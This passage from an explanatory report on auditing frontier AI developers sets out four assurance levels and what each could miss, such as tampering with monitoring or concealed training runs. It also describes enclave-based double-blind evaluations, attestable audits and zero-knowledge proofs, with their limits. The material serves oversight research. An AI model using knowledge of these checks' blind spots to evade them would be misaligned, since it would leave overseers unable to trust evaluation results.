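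The researchers matched these levels to the Code's three standards using their own interpretation, and they accept that others may read the Code differently. A developer could argue that questions and answers are enough for any model. The European Commission could settle this by publishing guidance on which models need which level.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report also needs to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a company.

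| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can find | What they could miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | Early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; hand-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Possible by early to mid-2026 |
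| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon.

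At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for whatever they cannot test. In the invented release, they could report finding no evidence in three weeks that the model could complete the attack. At AAL-2, they could rerun some of the company's own tests, check that the tested model was the one on sale, and compare the release decision with the written procedure. These checks cover most of the first five claims, but only for the parts of the company the auditors sample.

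AAL-3 would give auditors the authority to examine anything, and the company could not pay them. AAL-4 is for situations in which no party trusts another, such as a treaty between the United States and China. Several teams would make surprise inspections, and some would take chips apart to look for tampering.

By January 2026, auditors had clearly reached only AAL-1, and none appears to have publicly claimed a higher level since. METR's 11-week project at Anthropic resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length, interviews and use of private data. But METR was answering a single question, whereas AAL-2 also requires the auditor to reproduce tests and check the released system.

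The four levels mainly measure how well an auditor could catch a careless or dishonest company. But an honest company may not know about a hidden danger in its own model. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in alignment methods would remain a source of doubt at AAL-3. Even if auditors reached AAL-4 and were certain that Anthropic or OpenAI had told them everything it knew, the model could still behave in ways that neither they nor the company expected.

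### Proof that a test took place

Some claims need less trust, because a computer can produce evidence that a stated test ran on a stated model. The most developed method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can use one to test a model without seeing it, and without letting the developer see the questions:

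1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, the chip uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software inside.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and the fingerprint, to make sure that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
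4. Each side approves the other's code. If part of the code is secret, a program checks that the hidden part uses only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.

In August 2026 AVERI, Brundage's institute, used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that no model had seen. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that a 2024 trial had used only public stand-ins, including the very old model GPT-2. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinates the process.

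The technical report makes more cautious claims about secrecy than *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot. Removing all of Google's private code from the software that runs Gemini would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted an arrangement in which it could not inspect everything. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published code and confirm that they get an identical copy.

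The larger weakness is that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so AVERI had to trust Google more than users of an enclave should normally need to trust the cloud company. This doesn't suggest that Google looked at the questions, but a regulator testing a developer it distrusted should want a different company to run the computer.

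The public learned very little about Gemini from the exercise, because proof that a test took place is of little use to readers who can't see the result. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would publish the result. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and anyone can look up that statement in a public log. Customers who later use the model inside an enclave also receive proof that their answers come from the model that earned that score. This would largely solve the problem of developers testing one model and selling another.

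Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because the enclaves they used could not run on the specialised chips that AI models need. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and was over 100 times slower. They also had to compress the model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, after which its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. Newer chips have removed much of this overhead. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5% and say the main burden is now legal agreements and code review. But the Gemini test ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-chip systems for future work.

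A second method, the zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers that went into it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and says the proofs stay the same size however large the model is. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out how a developer could prove that its released model gets a particular result on stated test data while keeping the model secret. Short proofs are quick to check but can take a lot of computing to produce, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues judged this approach orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. A test in which the model uses hacking tools on a simulated network would be harder still to prove, since the proof would also have to cover the tools and the network.

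Neither method has become routine. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that it hopes will inform voluntary standards. For now, an enclave could help an outsider confirm a score and, with some more work, that customers are getting the tested model. It could not show whether the test was any good. In the invented release, the chip would sign a statement that the model had failed all 10 attempts even if the testers had given the model the wrong tools.
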